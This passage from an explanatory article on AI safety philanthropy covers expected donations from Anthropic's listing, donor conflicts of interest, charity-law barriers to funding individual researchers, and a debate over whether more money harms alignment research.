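| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, worth $74bn on 23 November | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $70bn on 23 November | Mostly from spring 2027 |
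| The seven founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112bn at the listing price | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The dates depend on lock-up periods, during which holders can't sell or give away most of their shares. These last up to 180 days for most staff and 365 days for the founders, and can end slightly earlier after quarterly results. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Employees may put their shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor later recommends gifts. The funds have no annual payout requirement, so money could stay in them for years.

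All of these amounts rise and fall with the share price. A one-dollar change in the price changes the combined value of the first two sources by about $1.6bn, so a two-cent change is about as much as the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years.

Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, or how much of that will go to individual researchers. But 1% of the $70bn from employees and the match would be $700m, enough for more than 4,600 two-year fellowships at $75,000 a year. The field would run out of plausible candidates, and of people able to judge them, long before it spent that much.

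Anthropic's staff may favour work that suits the company when they donate. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that nonprofits that test models, research alignment or design workable rules will benefit, while groups that want to stop AI development will get little. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has noted that its staff could become major donors to organisations that might review its safety claims. METR, which evaluates AI models, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but several other nonprofits have no published policy on donations from company staff.

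Most alignment researchers would therefore gain from this money, and the risk for them is narrower. A donor who works at Anthropic has probably concluded that advanced AI can be built safely and that experimenting on the newest models is a good way to learn how. Research that tries to improve Anthropic's methods fits this view well, but a researcher whose theory implies that no such method can work would be asking the donor to fund an argument for closing Anthropic.

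The donors' wealth adds a financial reason for reluctance. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI has begun to depend on AI companies' valuations. If a researcher produced strong evidence that companies should stop, the shares that fund the next grant would lose value. Even if everyone acted honestly, donors would have less money and make fewer grants, including to the researchers who had been right.

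Good Ventures partly shares this problem. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting from it, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In September 2026 a blogger, Kevin Bass, claimed that the stake compromised METR because Coefficient Giving supports METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares brought him no personal benefit, and Berger said they hadn't gone to Coefficient Giving. These replies answer the charge of personal gain well, but a nonprofit that holds the shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Protos cites no grant decision that this influenced.

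More hopefully, Anthropic's employees could greatly increase the number of separate funding decisions. About half of the company's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme, which makes more than 2,600 potential donors. Even if they broadly agree about AI, some will know a researcher whose odd ideas they trust, and none has to convince a committee. But busy people with new money tend to hire advisers, and Coefficient Giving and Longview are the obvious ones to ask. Berger, however, told an audience in July that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant.

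Researchers who resign from a job in expectation of this money also take a risk. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, promised large sums and then collapsed along with his companies. One forum commenter guessed that hundreds of people may have made hard-to-reverse career decisions because of the fund. Anthropic sells a real product, so recipients are unlikely to have to return money they have already spent, as some FTX grantees did. But a grant promised for next year could still disappear if the company's shares fell.

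### Why charities would rather pay organisations

Even a donor who wants to support an individual may find it much easier to pay an organisation. Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were well within what its parent charity could do, but a minority caused the legal trouble that Parikh described. These went to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy, and some also put the charity's reputation at risk. He thought the charity's caution was reasonable, but didn't want to keep making grants under those limits.

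A charity may spend money only on purposes that benefit the public, which makes it harder to fund an individual than another registered charity. A registered charity has already satisfied a regulator about its purposes, and has a board, accounts and a payroll. An individual has none of these, so the funder must show for itself that the money supports useful research and isn't just a gift to somebody its managers like. It may also have to check the recipient's identity, tax position and country, and keep records of why it chose them.

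Unconditional grants are particularly hard for a charity to justify, because the public benefit of "two years to think about whatever seems important" takes more explaining than that of "six months of experiments on deception in language models". Under American tax law, a private foundation that pays individuals to study or do research must get its selection procedure approved in advance and ask for a report at least once a year, or it owes a tax on the grant. The foundation can keep the report short, but it can't waive it.

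Much of the work of making a grant is the same for small and large grants. If the legal checks cost $2,000, they add 13% to a $15,000 grant but only 0.1% to a $2m grant. A funder with a lot of money and few staff will therefore prefer large grants.

The new money from Anthropic will make this problem worse. American law penalises a donor-advised fund that pays an individual directly, so money in these funds can reach an independent researcher only through an organisation. Anthropic also matches shares that employees pledge to charity, adding three for each share from longer-serving employees and one for each share from newer staff. With the higher match, an employee who pledges $100 of shares provides $400 for charity. If the same employee sold the shares and paid a researcher directly, the researcher would get $100, less any tax on the sale.

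Fiscal sponsors and regranting programmes are the usual way round this, but the charity in the middle must keep real control over the money, so the researcher needs its approval as well as the donor's. A donor can avoid all this by giving from their own taxed income, as the person who gave several thousand dollars to friends could.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, so it doesn't have to follow a foundation's rules on minimum spending and public tax returns. It has said it might directly pay groups of people affected by AI's impact on jobs. It could probably also pay individual researchers more easily than a foundation could. But Anthropic would choose the researchers, and Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told The New Indian Express that the fund's transparency is voluntary.

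### Whether more money attracts the wrong work

John Wentworth wrote on LessWrong that he would rather alignment research had no funding than public funding. Others in the discussion thought more money would obviously help, and one asked what would happen if the field had $100bn a year.

Wentworth expected a flood of people whose projects sounded like alignment but did nothing to solve it, and he thought they would soon make up more than 90% of the field. He described a "median researcher" problem, in which a field's typical researchers, more than its best ones, determine which work succeeds. Once most researchers can't tell good work from bad, they praise, teach and eventually fund more of the bad work. He thought something like this had happened in psychology, where the best researchers knew enough statistics to see through weak studies but the typical researcher didn't.

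Wentworth's other example was cancer research, where drugs fail in clinical trials more often than in other areas of medicine. He thought a tenfold cut in funding could plausibly lose few of the benefits. Cancer researchers can at least learn what works from clinical trials, but alignment researchers have no such test for the most dangerous problems, so he expected money to do more damage in alignment. He also thought public funding would speed up work that makes AI more capable.

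One critic answered that these were mostly objections to large amounts of money from any source, and that alignment was still a smaller field than linguistics. In this critic's experience, private funders also judged proposals by superficial signs. The critic preferred the simpler theory that more secure jobs lead more people to work on the problem. France, which pays for an unusually large number of permanent posts, had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the most famous prize in mathematics, against 15 for the much larger United States. Another commenter replied that anyone with enough training can check a proof, but an alignment paper can contain valid mathematics that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

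Both predictions could come true at the same time. Suppose that 20 of a field's 100 researchers are working on the real problem. New money brings in another 900, but only 5% of them, or 45 people, do the same. The field now has 65 useful researchers, more than three times as many as before. But a newcomer who picks a mentor at random now has a 6.5% chance of finding one of them, down from 20%. A funder who asks a random expert for advice has the same problem.

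Wentworth worried that as the share of good researchers fell, they would struggle to find one another and newcomers would learn the wrong things. His critic cared more that the number of good researchers was rising. The extra money has probably helped if the 65 good researchers can recognise each other, but it may well have hurt if they need grants and jobs from the other 935.

Long unconditional grants should reduce this danger for their holders, who don't need the majority's approval for a while. They are also closer to a French mathematics post than a series of short project grants is. But they could attract more of the wrong applicants, because somebody who is good at winning grants would much rather win two unsupervised years than three months of supervised work.

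Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168m in 2024 to $351m in 2025, and should exceed $1bn in 2026. The proposals it receives now include far larger budgets, and most of its grants of over $20m for reducing global catastrophic risks date from this year.

More money doesn't necessarily lead to more long-term funding for individuals. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety staff at 70, so each has about $14m to give away for the year. To spend that on two-year fellowships at $75,000 a year, each of them would have to choose 95 people, or nearly two a week. One grant to a large organisation would use the same money and leave time to investigate it properly.
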